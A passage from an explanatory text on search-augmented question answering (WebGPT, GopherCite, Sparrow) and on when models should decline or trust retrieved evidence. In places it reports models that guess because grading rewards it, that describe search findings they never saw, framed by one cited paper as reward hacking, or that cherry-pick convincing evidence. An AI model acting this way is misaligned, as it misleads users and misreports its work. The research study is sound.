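A model that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would produce the same mix of good and bad answers as they did, so raters would prefer its answers half the time. An imitator might do slightly better by being more consistent, since it can learn what demonstrators usually do without copying every careless search. But imitation alone doesn't train it to produce anything better than a typical demonstration.

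The plain cloned model would probably win only about 37% of comparisons with the demonstrators. Best-of-64 won 68% of its comparisons with the cloned model, a lead of 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, and 56% of those with the demonstrators, a lead of 0.24. That puts the cloned model about 0.51 points behind the demonstrators. This estimate is rough because it assumes that results from separate comparisons fit on one scale. If it is about right, WebGPT needed human feedback and 64 attempts at each question to outperform people who had answered once.

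The 56% shows that a model with a browser can find and use evidence well enough to compete with people using the same browser, but it measures overall usefulness. OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT described the model and the people as similar on factual accuracy alone.

It also doesn't show that the model had as much knowledge as the demonstrators. Most of them were probably not experts on the questions they answered, so they had learned much of what they knew from pages they had just read. Quotes can supply the same information to a model. WebGPT might have compared less well with specialists.

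The raters' lack of expertise also matters. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare answers and explain their choices. They then analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 from WebGPT's raters. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 times for WebGPT's raters. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for the specialists and 6 times for WebGPT's raters. WebGPT's raters gave more weight than the specialists to conciseness and specific details.

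In one comparison, a specialist noticed that an answer about blood clots wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. A rater who only checks references could miss an error like that. The two groups judged different questions, and WebGPT's raters wrote much shorter explanations, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Still, the 56% preference for WebGPT might not have held among specialists.

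A small test on trivia questions measures more directly what search adds. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to give short answers to questions from TriviaQA, once from memory and once with the output of the cloned WebGPT model in its input. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 69.5% overall, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that didn't overlap with the TriviaQA training set. Search therefore supplied many facts that GPT-3 could not produce from memory, but GPT-3 still failed to answer almost half of the non-overlapping questions correctly.

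### The errors that remained

WebGPT still made false statements. Its developers say these were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information from sources, and seldom wild inventions. They didn't measure hallucination directly on ELI5, because raters found subtle cases hard to spot. They believed WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, partly because earlier research had found that retrieval reduces hallucination, and partly because WebGPT was about as accurate as the demonstrators.

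Chen and colleagues later had human annotators check answers to 100 ELI5 questions sentence by sentence. The annotators found that WebGPT's quotes fully supported 95% of its sentences. GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model without WebGPT's specialised training, reached 85% when given the same quotes and 73% when given the demonstrators' quotes. WebGPT's training and its fuller quotes both seem to have helped.

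They also looked at the 17 WebGPT sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven combined information from the quotes incorrectly, and the other ten added something the quotes didn't contain. GPT-3.5 with the same quotes made the first kind of mistake in only 3 of 25 cases, so faulty synthesis does seem more typical of WebGPT, though it accounted for less than half of this small sample. In one example of faulty synthesis, the sources said that explosions produce larger P waves than earthquakes do, and the answer reversed the two.

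An added statement can still be true. Chen and colleagues' examples of content missing from the sources include a sentence saying that people can buy shares through a broker.

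## GopherCite: answers with word-for-word quotes

GopherCite, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in March 2022, answers a question with a short claim and a word-for-word quote from a web page. It sends the question to Google and reads the pages that come back, instead of browsing as WebGPT does. DeepMind's language model Gopher wrote GopherCite's training examples, and people chose which ones to keep.

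The announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), compares Gopher's and GopherCite's answers when asked how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher answered from memory and listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but Lake Placid didn't host the 1936 Games. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that lists 1932 and 1980.

### From question to quote

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how the system answers a question:

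1. It sends the question to Google and downloads the text of up to ten results.
2. It cuts each page down to the part around the snippet that Google displayed, so that the text fits in the model's input.
3. A fine-tuned version of Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, writes up to 64 candidate replies. It reads one page for each candidate and goes round the pages in turn.
4. A reward model scores every candidate.
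5. The system returns the candidate with the highest score, or "I don't know" if even that score is too low.

Each candidate consists of a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page, separated by special markers. In one example about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence that mentions the "talking Great Dane".

WebGPT learned to search from people whose background knowledge shaped their queries. GopherCite avoids that part of the knowledge gap because it doesn't learn to search, but it also can't try a better query when the first one fails. Best-of-n partly makes up for this. With 64 candidates and ten pages, the model generates six or seven candidates from each page, and choosing the best candidate also chooses the page. However, each candidate draws on only one page, so if two pages give different dates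 for the same event, the model never has both in its context.

### Keeping the quotes exact

A language model can miscopy text that is in its input. After fine-tuning, Gopher copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time, and software took care of the rest. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one, so software can block a token by removing its score. GopherCite's software keeps track of which part of the reply the model is writing:

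| Part of the reply | What the model may write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anything |
| Title | Only the exact title of a page in the input |
| Quote | Only text that starts or continues a passage from the input, or the marker that ends the quote |

In the invented bridges example, suppose the page says "The bridge opened in 1931" and the model has copied everything up to the date. The software allows "1931" and blocks "1913", unless the same words come before 1913 elsewhere in the input. But it doesn't restrict the claim, so the model can still write 1913 there, next to a quote that says 1931.

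Newer models still miscopy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights to reproduce particular passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random keys. On average, 52% of the copies were exact. Blocking any text that didn't continue the source, much as GopherCite does, left the average at 52%, because such a rule doesn't determine where the requested passage starts and stops. A small trained add-on that controls when to start and stop copying raised the average to 70%. GopherCite's task is easier, since any genuine passage counts as an exact quote.

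In some current systems, software inserts the quotes, so the model doesn't have to copy them. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for software developers, the company's software splits documents into sentences, and its Claude models output references to those sentences in a standard format. The software then fills in the quoted text and its location. Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents, but not that every fact the model extracts will have a citation.

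### Training on the model's own answers

Menick and colleagues considered human demonstrations too expensive, so they put a few worked examples in Gopher's input and had it write tens of thousands of candidate replies. The questions came mainly from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions people typed into Google. Natural Questions already included human answers with evidence, but models trained on those answers in early tests were poor and showed little variety.

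Paid raters then judged whether each reply was plausible and supported. A reply was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic response to the question. It was supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Only replies that met both criteria became examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model then wrote new replies for the raters to judge. The team went through this loop four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations.

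The raters for the training data had to agree with the researchers' own judgements at least 85% of the time, and only 24 of the first 100 applicants did. The researchers instructed them to use only what was on the screen and not to search the web.

This closes much of the knowledge gap between the writer of the training examples and the model that learns from them. A human demonstrator can draw on knowledge the model lacks, but Gopher wrote the examples using only the question, the retrieved text and its own memory, and the model that learned from them started with the same memory.

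Having the model write the examples isn't enough by itself, since the model that Becker and colleagues trained on its own unchecked answers did no better than the one trained on human answers. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), however, reports that on questions about products, models trained on machine-written answers hallucinated less than models trained on crowdsourced ones. A model's own answers worked about as well as those of the more capable GPT-4o, possibly because a model learns more easily from familiar wording.

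How raters filter the answers also affects whether the model learns to guess. Suppose Gopher had guessed the bridges' opening dates from memory, and raters had looked up each date and kept only the correct guesses. Training on those answers would have taught the model to guess, because they would have looked just like answers from people who knew the dates. GopherCite's raters instead kept answers they could verify from a quote in the model's input. Their outside knowledge still had a small effect, because they were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false.

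Menick and colleagues also made sure that the training input always included the quoted page, with the quoted passage in it. A third of the examples had only that page, and the rest had up to five pages in random order. The model could therefore learn to take its answer from the text, unlike the system that Krishna and colleagues tested, whose training answers had little to do with the retrieved passages.

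GopherCite's fine-tuning data included no failed searches, so it learned to answer every question. *Winning Big with Small Models* addresses this problem by adding "I don't know" answers for unanswerable questions and failed retrieval. GopherCite relies on its reward model instead.

### The answer comes before the quote

Because the model writes from left to right, the order of the three parts matters. If c is the retrieved text, the probability of a whole reply is

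P(answer, quote | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) · P(quote | answer, question, c)

The model writes its answer with the page in its context, then picks a quote to go with that answer. WebGPT collects quotes first and writes its answer from them.

Putting the answer first lets developers measure the probability the model assigns to an answer without the quote affecting the figure. They can also give the model a claim from elsewhere and have it find evidence. But the model may answer from memory and then look for a passage that fits. If the answer is a wrong guess, the second half of the formula takes it as given, just as the model in the earlier example carried on as if "Maxwell" had written the paper.

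For the first ELI5 examples, Gopher wrote only the claim, and software then attached the most similar fragments of the page as evidence.

In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), a podcast interview with one of GopherCite's developers, the host Daniel Filan worried that this training rewards the model for inventing convincing evidence. Irving replied that the model reads the page before it answers, so its developers at least know which page it had. He looked to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to find out where an answer really came from. Menick and colleagues also do not try to guarantee that a quote is the reason for the claim, and other researchers have since tested whether it is.

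### The reward model sees only the quote

The reward model is a smaller version of Gopher with 7 billion weights. It learned from about 33,000 comparisons between two replies, and also learned to predict whether raters would find a reply both supported and plausible. Some of the comparisons came from a fact-checking dataset. In some of those, both replies gave the same answer, but one had a real supporting quote and the other had random sentences. These pairs should help the reward model recognise irrelevant quotes.

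The reward model can't detect when a quote leaves out something important, because its input contains the quote but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues designed it this way so that it and human users would evaluate the same material. Checking a short quote is also much faster than reading whole pages.

Suppose a page says, "Guidebooks claim that the bridge opened in 1931, but council records show 1934." The model could answer 1931 and quote "the bridge opened in 1931". The quote is genuine and seems to prove the claim, so a rater or the reward model would probably accept it. The model had the full sentence in its input, but the rater and the reward model didn't, so training can't penalise the omission.

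Best-of-64 could make this worse, since it picks the most convincing of 64 candidates. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method allows cherry-picked evidence, such as a study that other researchers failed to replicate. They suggest having a second model look for quotes that count against the claim.

### How often the quotes supported the answers

The main tests used 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. The table shows how often raters judged a reply both supported and plausible. Some versions of the system were also trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

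| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, quotes constrained to be exact | – | 20.7% |
| Prompted Gopher, best-matching sentences as evidence | – | 42.1% |
| SFT, one sample | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| RL, one sample | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| RL, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
| Human answers with human-chosen evidence | 83.5% | – |

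On Natural Questions, the best system came close to the human reference. The margins of error are about six points either way, so there may be no real difference. When raters compared the two directly, they preferred GopherCite 49.5% of the time. On ELI5, they preferred it to top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, compared with 69% for WebGPT. But Menick and colleagues used only questions whose top Reddit answer linked to a source, which made those answers better than usual. This restriction probably also made the questions easier to answer with evidence.

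Even after training with the right page in the input, only about half of the model's single samples passed on Natural Questions. Choosing among 64 samples added about 30 points. Some of that gain presumably comes from trying more pages, so it doesn't show how much better the model would be at using any one page.

Reinforcement learning helped when the model gave just one answer. With best-of-64, it helped on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suspect that the training made the samples less varied, which leaves less to choose from. The training also used four times as many questions from ELI5 as from Natural Questions.

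The first row of the table shows that a genuine quote may not support the answer it accompanies. The row covers Gopher before fine-tuning, with a few examples in its input and software that kept its quotes exact. Raters judged only 20.7% of its replies both supported and plausible. The rate doubled when software instead attached the page's best-matching sentences to a finished answer. Some replies in both rows must have failed because the answer was implausible, so not every failure was due to the quote.

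Two of GopherCite's own mistakes are clearer. Asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it answered Castleford, with a quote that covered the team but not the river or the county. Asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", it gave an exact date in March 1977 and quoted a verse with no date in it. A user who reads the verse can see that it doesn't support the answer, which is an advantage over an answer without a quote.

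Raters seem to have checked the quotes as well as the answers. When Menick and colleagues paired the correct human answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, only 3.5% passed, and when they used the article's first sentence instead, 19.1% passed.

Finding the right passage is still hard. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar format, with a document label and an exact quote after every claim. In one version, software enforced the format. On questions written by experts in 32 fields, a model with 8 billion weights scored 65.8 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 27.2 for quoting the right passages.

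### Declining to answer

GopherCite outputs "I don't know" instead of its best candidate answer when that answer's reward score is below a threshold set by its developers. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions, and its remaining answers are better. When it answered 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible.

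Taking those rates as exactly 90% and 80% gives the following results for every 100 questions:

| Questions answered | Supported and plausible | Not both | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

The threshold removes more than half of the bad answers, but it also withholds good ones. About 17 of the 30 declined questions on Natural Questions, and about 11 on ELI5, would have received a good answer. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

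With the threshold, GopherCite's answers on Natural Questions passed more often than the human reference answers, but the human answers covered every question. People might also do better if they could skip the hardest questions, but Menick and colleagues left testing this for later work.

The reward score was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the probability the model gave to its own reply. The model still writes an answer to every question, even when search finds nothing, and the system hides answers with unconvincing quotes, so the threshold doesn't teach the model to recognise what it doesn't know. A false answer with a convincing quote gets through, as often happened on questions built around common misconceptions. Irving told AXRP that the team had no good estimate of how many supported and plausible answers were correct, but thought that false ones were quite infrequent.

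### Claims that no short quotation can support

For some true statements, there is no passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Unless someone has written that sentence, the evidence is a list of every president's occupations. Another example is that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Wikipedia contains all the information needed to check this, but no single article states it. Other claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them, but GopherCite can give only one quote.

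Irving had worked on summarisation earlier because it seemed self-contained, but he found that good summaries explain jargon or convert currencies using information that isn't in the original article. This was one reason for building a system that could look things up.

Yeginbergen and colleagues ran into the same limit. They removed about 350 questions from one factual collection because the accompanying documents didn't state the evidence directly. On the remaining questions, the models still failed to produce a valid answer with exact quotes about 40% of the time, even after several attempts, and returned a message that they couldn't answer from the documents. One likely reason is that some of the remaining documents also lacked a statement to quote.

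Menick and colleagues suggest debate for handling negative claims. To test the claim that no president has been an AI researcher, a second model would search for one who had, and the claim would stand if it found none. They think statistical claims need something stronger. In GopherCite itself, raters reject a claim that its quote can't prove, so training does little to encourage such claims. If the model does make one, the reward model will probably give it a low score, and the user will see "I don't know", just as they would if the model had made a wild guess.

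## Sparrow, and when to search, answer from memory or decline

GopherCite treats every input as a question to answer with a quote, which doesn't suit a conversation. "How are you?" needs no evidence, and "What do they do up there?" is useless as a search query without the messages before it. So Sparrow, a chat system that DeepMind presented in September 2022, has to decide whether to search as well as what to search for. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe how they built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

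### Searching as a turn in the conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a script in which each turn begins with a speaker's name. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues added two speakers, Search Query and Search Result. The model writes a query as the Search Query turn, and software sends it to Google. The software then takes a fragment of up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google displays and inserts it as the Search Result turn. The model writes its reply with this fragment in its input, and the user sees the fragment beside the reply. Because the query can draw on the whole script, Sparrow can work out that "they" in a question refers to the astronauts the user mentioned earlier.

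Sparrow was given a hand-written prompt to make it produce search queries, and it learned from raters' comparisons of the results rather than from human demonstrations of searching. Each comparison had four replies to the same message, two written from memory and two written after a search. The rater's choice therefore reflected the quality of the reply and the query behind it, and whether evidence was useful. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) credits this mix of replies with teaching the reward model when an answer needs evidence.

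Like GopherCite, Sparrow therefore avoids WebGPT's problem with demonstrators' background knowledge. A smaller problem may remain, because a rater who already knows a fact may see no need for a search even when the model needs one.

### Choosing among eight replies

In its main version, Sparrow answers a message as follows:

1. It writes four replies from memory.
2. It writes two search queries and takes two results from each.
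3. It writes one reply for each of the four results.
4. Two reward models score all eight replies, and the user sees the best one, with its evidence if it has any.

The score of a reply is

e^r / (e^r + e^r̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's score from a reward model trained on the raters' preferences, and r̄ is the average score, so the first factor is 1/2 for a reply with an average score. The q values come from a second reward model, which estimates the probability that the reply follows each of Sparrow's rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings.

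Sparrow has no separate rule for when to use evidence, so if a reply from memory scores highest, the user sees no evidence. The team also tested a method that uses less compute, in which the model searches only if it rates Search Query as more likely than itself to speak next.

### How well Sparrow used evidence

Raters judged whether replies were supported and plausible, as they had for GopherCite. The table covers turns where they thought a reply needed evidence. Its last column is the product of the other two percentages.

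| System | Supported and plausible, when it showed evidence | How often it showed evidence | Share of all these turns with a supported and plausible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searches | 61% (1,983 replies) | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best-of-8 | 71% (345) | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-8 | 76% (364) | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best-of-8) | 78% (220) | 84% | 66% |

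The 78% has a margin of error of about five points either way at 90% confidence. (The 2.8 points given in the paper is one standard error.) Sparrow leads the model that always searches by 17 points in the first column but only about 5 in the last, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out evidence on turns where it would have been weak.

Leaving out evidence was often reasonable. Sparrow's choice of whether to give evidence matched the raters' judgment in more than 90% of 631 turns, though the test included 100 conversational questions, many of them presumably easy to classify. In 7% of cases the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. For half of these, the raters changed their minds after reading the reply. In the others, Sparrow had correctly declined to answer a medical question, the rater had made a mistake, or the search results were so poor that a reply from memory scored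 higher.

A supported reply can still be false, so some of the authors fact-checked 200 conversations in which people had asked factual questions of their own choice. Half were with Sparrow and half with prompted Chinchilla without search. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% of Chinchilla's. If only "true" counts, the figures are 63% and 44%. The people who held the conversations found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for Chinchilla.

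These comparisons don't isolate the effect of search, since Sparrow also benefited from further training and best-of-8. The researchers were also rating their own system, and could often have recognised it by its evidence. They stress that nobody was trying to make Sparrow fail in these conversations, and that false answers aren't hard to find if one tries.

Sparrow also reads only one fragment at a time, often copies it word for word, and does not check whether the source is trustworthy. It sometimes found convincing web pages to back up medical or financial advice that its rules forbade. On 121 ELI5 questions, with both systems required to use evidence, raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, compared with 59% for GopherCite. That difference is within the margin of error, and raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

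### When the evidence is enough

When search results are poor, Sparrow tends to answer from memory, whereas GopherCite can return "I don't know". Sparrow's users then see a reply without evidence and can't tell whether the reply needed no evidence or the search failed. Reinforcement learning also seems to have made Sparrow less likely to say it doesn't know. On a test of social bias that includes questions with too little information to answer, it declined less often than the original model and tended to choose the stereotyped answer.

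To decide whether to answer or decline, a system needs to tell whether it has found enough information. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a test that uses only the question and the retrieved text. The text is sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can run it before replying, but a page with a wrong date still passes.

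Joren and colleagues took 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts and labelled by hand whether each text was sufficient to answer its question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Five models from 2024 declined to answer 50% to 73% of the 52 or so pairs with insufficient text and gave wrong answers to 15% to 40%. Most of the remaining answers were correct guesses or came from memory.

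On larger collections of questions, leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient text. Often they could answer from memory. Sometimes the question had only two possible answers, or the text contained one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest from memory. To keep some of these correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate and had the model decline when the combined score was too low. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%.

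Passages that narrow down an answer without settling it are especially hard to handle. *CLADE* (2026) examines how a passage that gives only the broader category an answer belongs to can make a model guess when it would otherwise have declined. In the invented bridges example, a passage saying that a bridge opened "in the early 1930s" might rule out one of three dates. The model's best guess would then be right 57% of the time instead of 40%, which is still unreliable.

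### Search can discourage declining

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about future events, had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models declined fewer of the unanswerable ones with search (47.7%) than without it (54.7%).

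Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so the harm seems slight for most models. Models declined more often when the retrieved text said the answer was unknown, but probably no such text exists for many obscure questions.

An ordinary search tool also returns its top results even if none of them contains the answer, so it doesn't show when a search has failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tried a tool that reports failure. For 557 questions, they deleted the passages containing the answers from a searchable copy of Wikipedia and had the tool report to the model that it had found no reliable results.

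On average, two Qwen3 models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24% of the questions when they received irrelevant passages and 84% when the tool reported failure. Their wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%.

After a reported failure, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went on answering from memory, declining only 3% of the questions and getting 39% right. With an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, they declined 17%. On the 257 questions from Natural Questions, the instruction made Opus 5.5 decline 21 percentage points more often, but its correct answers fell by 19 points and its wrong ones by only 2. The automatic scoring overcounts wrong answers, so these figures are rough, but the model seems to have withheld mainly answers that would have been correct.

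Whether that is a failure depends on what the assistant is for. A law firm may want an answer only if its documents support it, while someone asking for the name of the Han Solo film would rather have the name than a refusal. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models sometimes declined even when the retrieved text contained enough information, and some did so much more often than others.

The tool in these experiments had exact information about which answers were missing, but a real one has to estimate this. The detector that caught the most failures used a language model to judge the search results. On one set of questions, it caught 61% of the failures but also rejected the results for 28% of the answerable questions. On the other set, the figures were 71% and 36%.

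Instructions to decline are also unreliable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that they stop working for small models when a passage contains a plausible wrong answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning don't consistently do better on unanswerable questions.

### Why grading rewards guessing

How developers grade models may explain much of this reluctance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and declining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, which favours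 models that guess.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Vempala and three OpenAI researchers looked at ten popular tests. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, also from OpenAI, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. So o4-mini had the higher accuracy, with 24% right against 22%, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

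The argument still holds when the assistant can search. Search raises p for many questions, but some searches fail and some questions have no available answer. In those cases, a guess still has a small chance of earning a point, while declining has none.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract L points for a wrong answer and to state the penalty in the question. The expected score of answering is then

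p − (1 − p) · L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

In the bridges example, if the search finds nothing, the model's best guess is right 40% of the time. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing earns 0.4 points on average. With a penalty of 1, it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so declining is better. If a retrieved passage raises the chance of being right to 57%, answering is worthwhile at a penalty of 1 but not at 3.

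For the whole assistant, suppose again that search finds the right passage for 80 of 100 questions and the model answers 97% of those correctly. For the other 20, it can give its best guess or decline:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 70.4 |
| 9 | −44.0 | 56.0 |

Guessing adds 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so declining is better if each wrong answer loses more than two-thirds of a point.

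Stating the penalty helps only if models can judge how likely they are to be right. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two experimentally. Results from Search-R1, another model that Chandradevan and colleagues tested, hint at the role of incentives. Its developers had rewarded it only for matching the correct answer, and it declined to answer less than 1% of the time even when the tool reported failure. In 72% of its wrong answers after such reports, its reasoning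 described a finding it had never seen.

### Training a model to decline

Training a model on examples of "I don't know" doesn't always make it decline more often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 whose text was insufficient. On one set of test questions, the model declined 11.8% of the time before this training and 2.2% afterwards.

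*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) had better results with matched examples, in which the same question appears with supporting, conflicting and unhelpful text. Because only the evidence differs, the model has to use it to decide whether to answer. The paper reports that models learned to decline after failed searches without a measurable loss of accuracy elsewhere, but it leaves open how to handle partly relevant evidence.

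Another option is to reward declining during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia, giving it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they skipped fine-tuning on example searches and gave just 0.05 points for declining, the model soon declined 99.9% of the questions, because declining is much easier to learn than a search with several steps.

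They then made the reward depend on the question. If the model had previously answered it correctly with probability p, declining earned roughly

1 − p^0.2

plus or minus a correction that kept the overall rate of declining near its target. For a question the model got right half the time, declining earned about 0.13 points, so trying was better. For one it got right 5% of the time, declining earned about 0.45, far more than the 0.05 it could expect from an answer. The break-even point is a success rate of about 25%.

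With this reward, and with example searches to start from, the model declined 19% of test questions. Wrong answers fell from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions, while correct ones fell only from 55 to 53. Zhang and colleagues warn that, because the reward depends on what the model could already answer, models may learn to decline more often on subjects they handle poorly, such as minority cultures.

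## What models do when memory and evidence disagree

A model may not base its answer on what a search finds, even when the search succeeds. Evidence changes the model's input, but the weights that process this input also hold the model's memory. For example, a retrieved page might say that a bridge opened in 1934, while most of the text the model saw in pretraining said 1931. The page makes 1934 a more likely answer, but the model could still give either year because its memory favors 1931.

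### The substitution experiment

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out what became the standard test:

1. Ask a model a question with a passage that contains the answer, and keep the question only if the model gets it right.
2. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, such as one country for another.
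3. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

In one example, the edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

They summarise the results as a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions that get the original answer and p_s the share that get the substitute.

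Their main model was T5, an older Google language model, which they fine-tuned on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. M was 29.5% on questions from the training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared there. Much of the memory that competed with the passage therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning. On the training questions, M rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

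Poor retrieval during training also raised M. When the training passages often lacked the answer, the model learned to rely on memory, much as Krishna and colleagues' system had. In contrast, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports on a system trained with many passages per question, which usually included the answer. Its M was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

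M leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. These were common, since T5 rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. A low M can also mean that the model never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. The first step of the experiment doesn't rule this out, because the model answers correctly with the unedited passage in its input.

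### Crude edits and convincing passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested memory directly by first asking eight models each question without a passage. They suspected that passages edited by swapping words were too easy to reject. For example, one edited passage named London as the capital of the USA but then mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write a new passage in support of each false answer.

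The models often kept their remembered answers when given passages with swapped words, but switched when given fluent passages. With two fluent passages against the remembered answer and none for it, M was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The same models responded differently to the two kinds of passage, so newer models alone don't explain the contrast with the 2021 results.

When the input contained one passage supporting the model's own answer and one contradicting it, M rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. On questions about the most popular subjects, GPT-4's M reached about 80%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although each model had written the passage that supported its own answer and may have favoured familiar wording. M also depended on the order of the passages. For Llama 2 7B, it was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

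If every passage in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore also counted cases where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. To alter the answers in the passages, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, heavily or comically. The table shows four of their six models. The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers matched neither the passage nor the model's memory.

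| Model | Memory right, passage wrong: followed passage | Memory right, passage wrong: kept to memory | Passage right, memory wrong: followed passage | Passage right, memory wrong: kept to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

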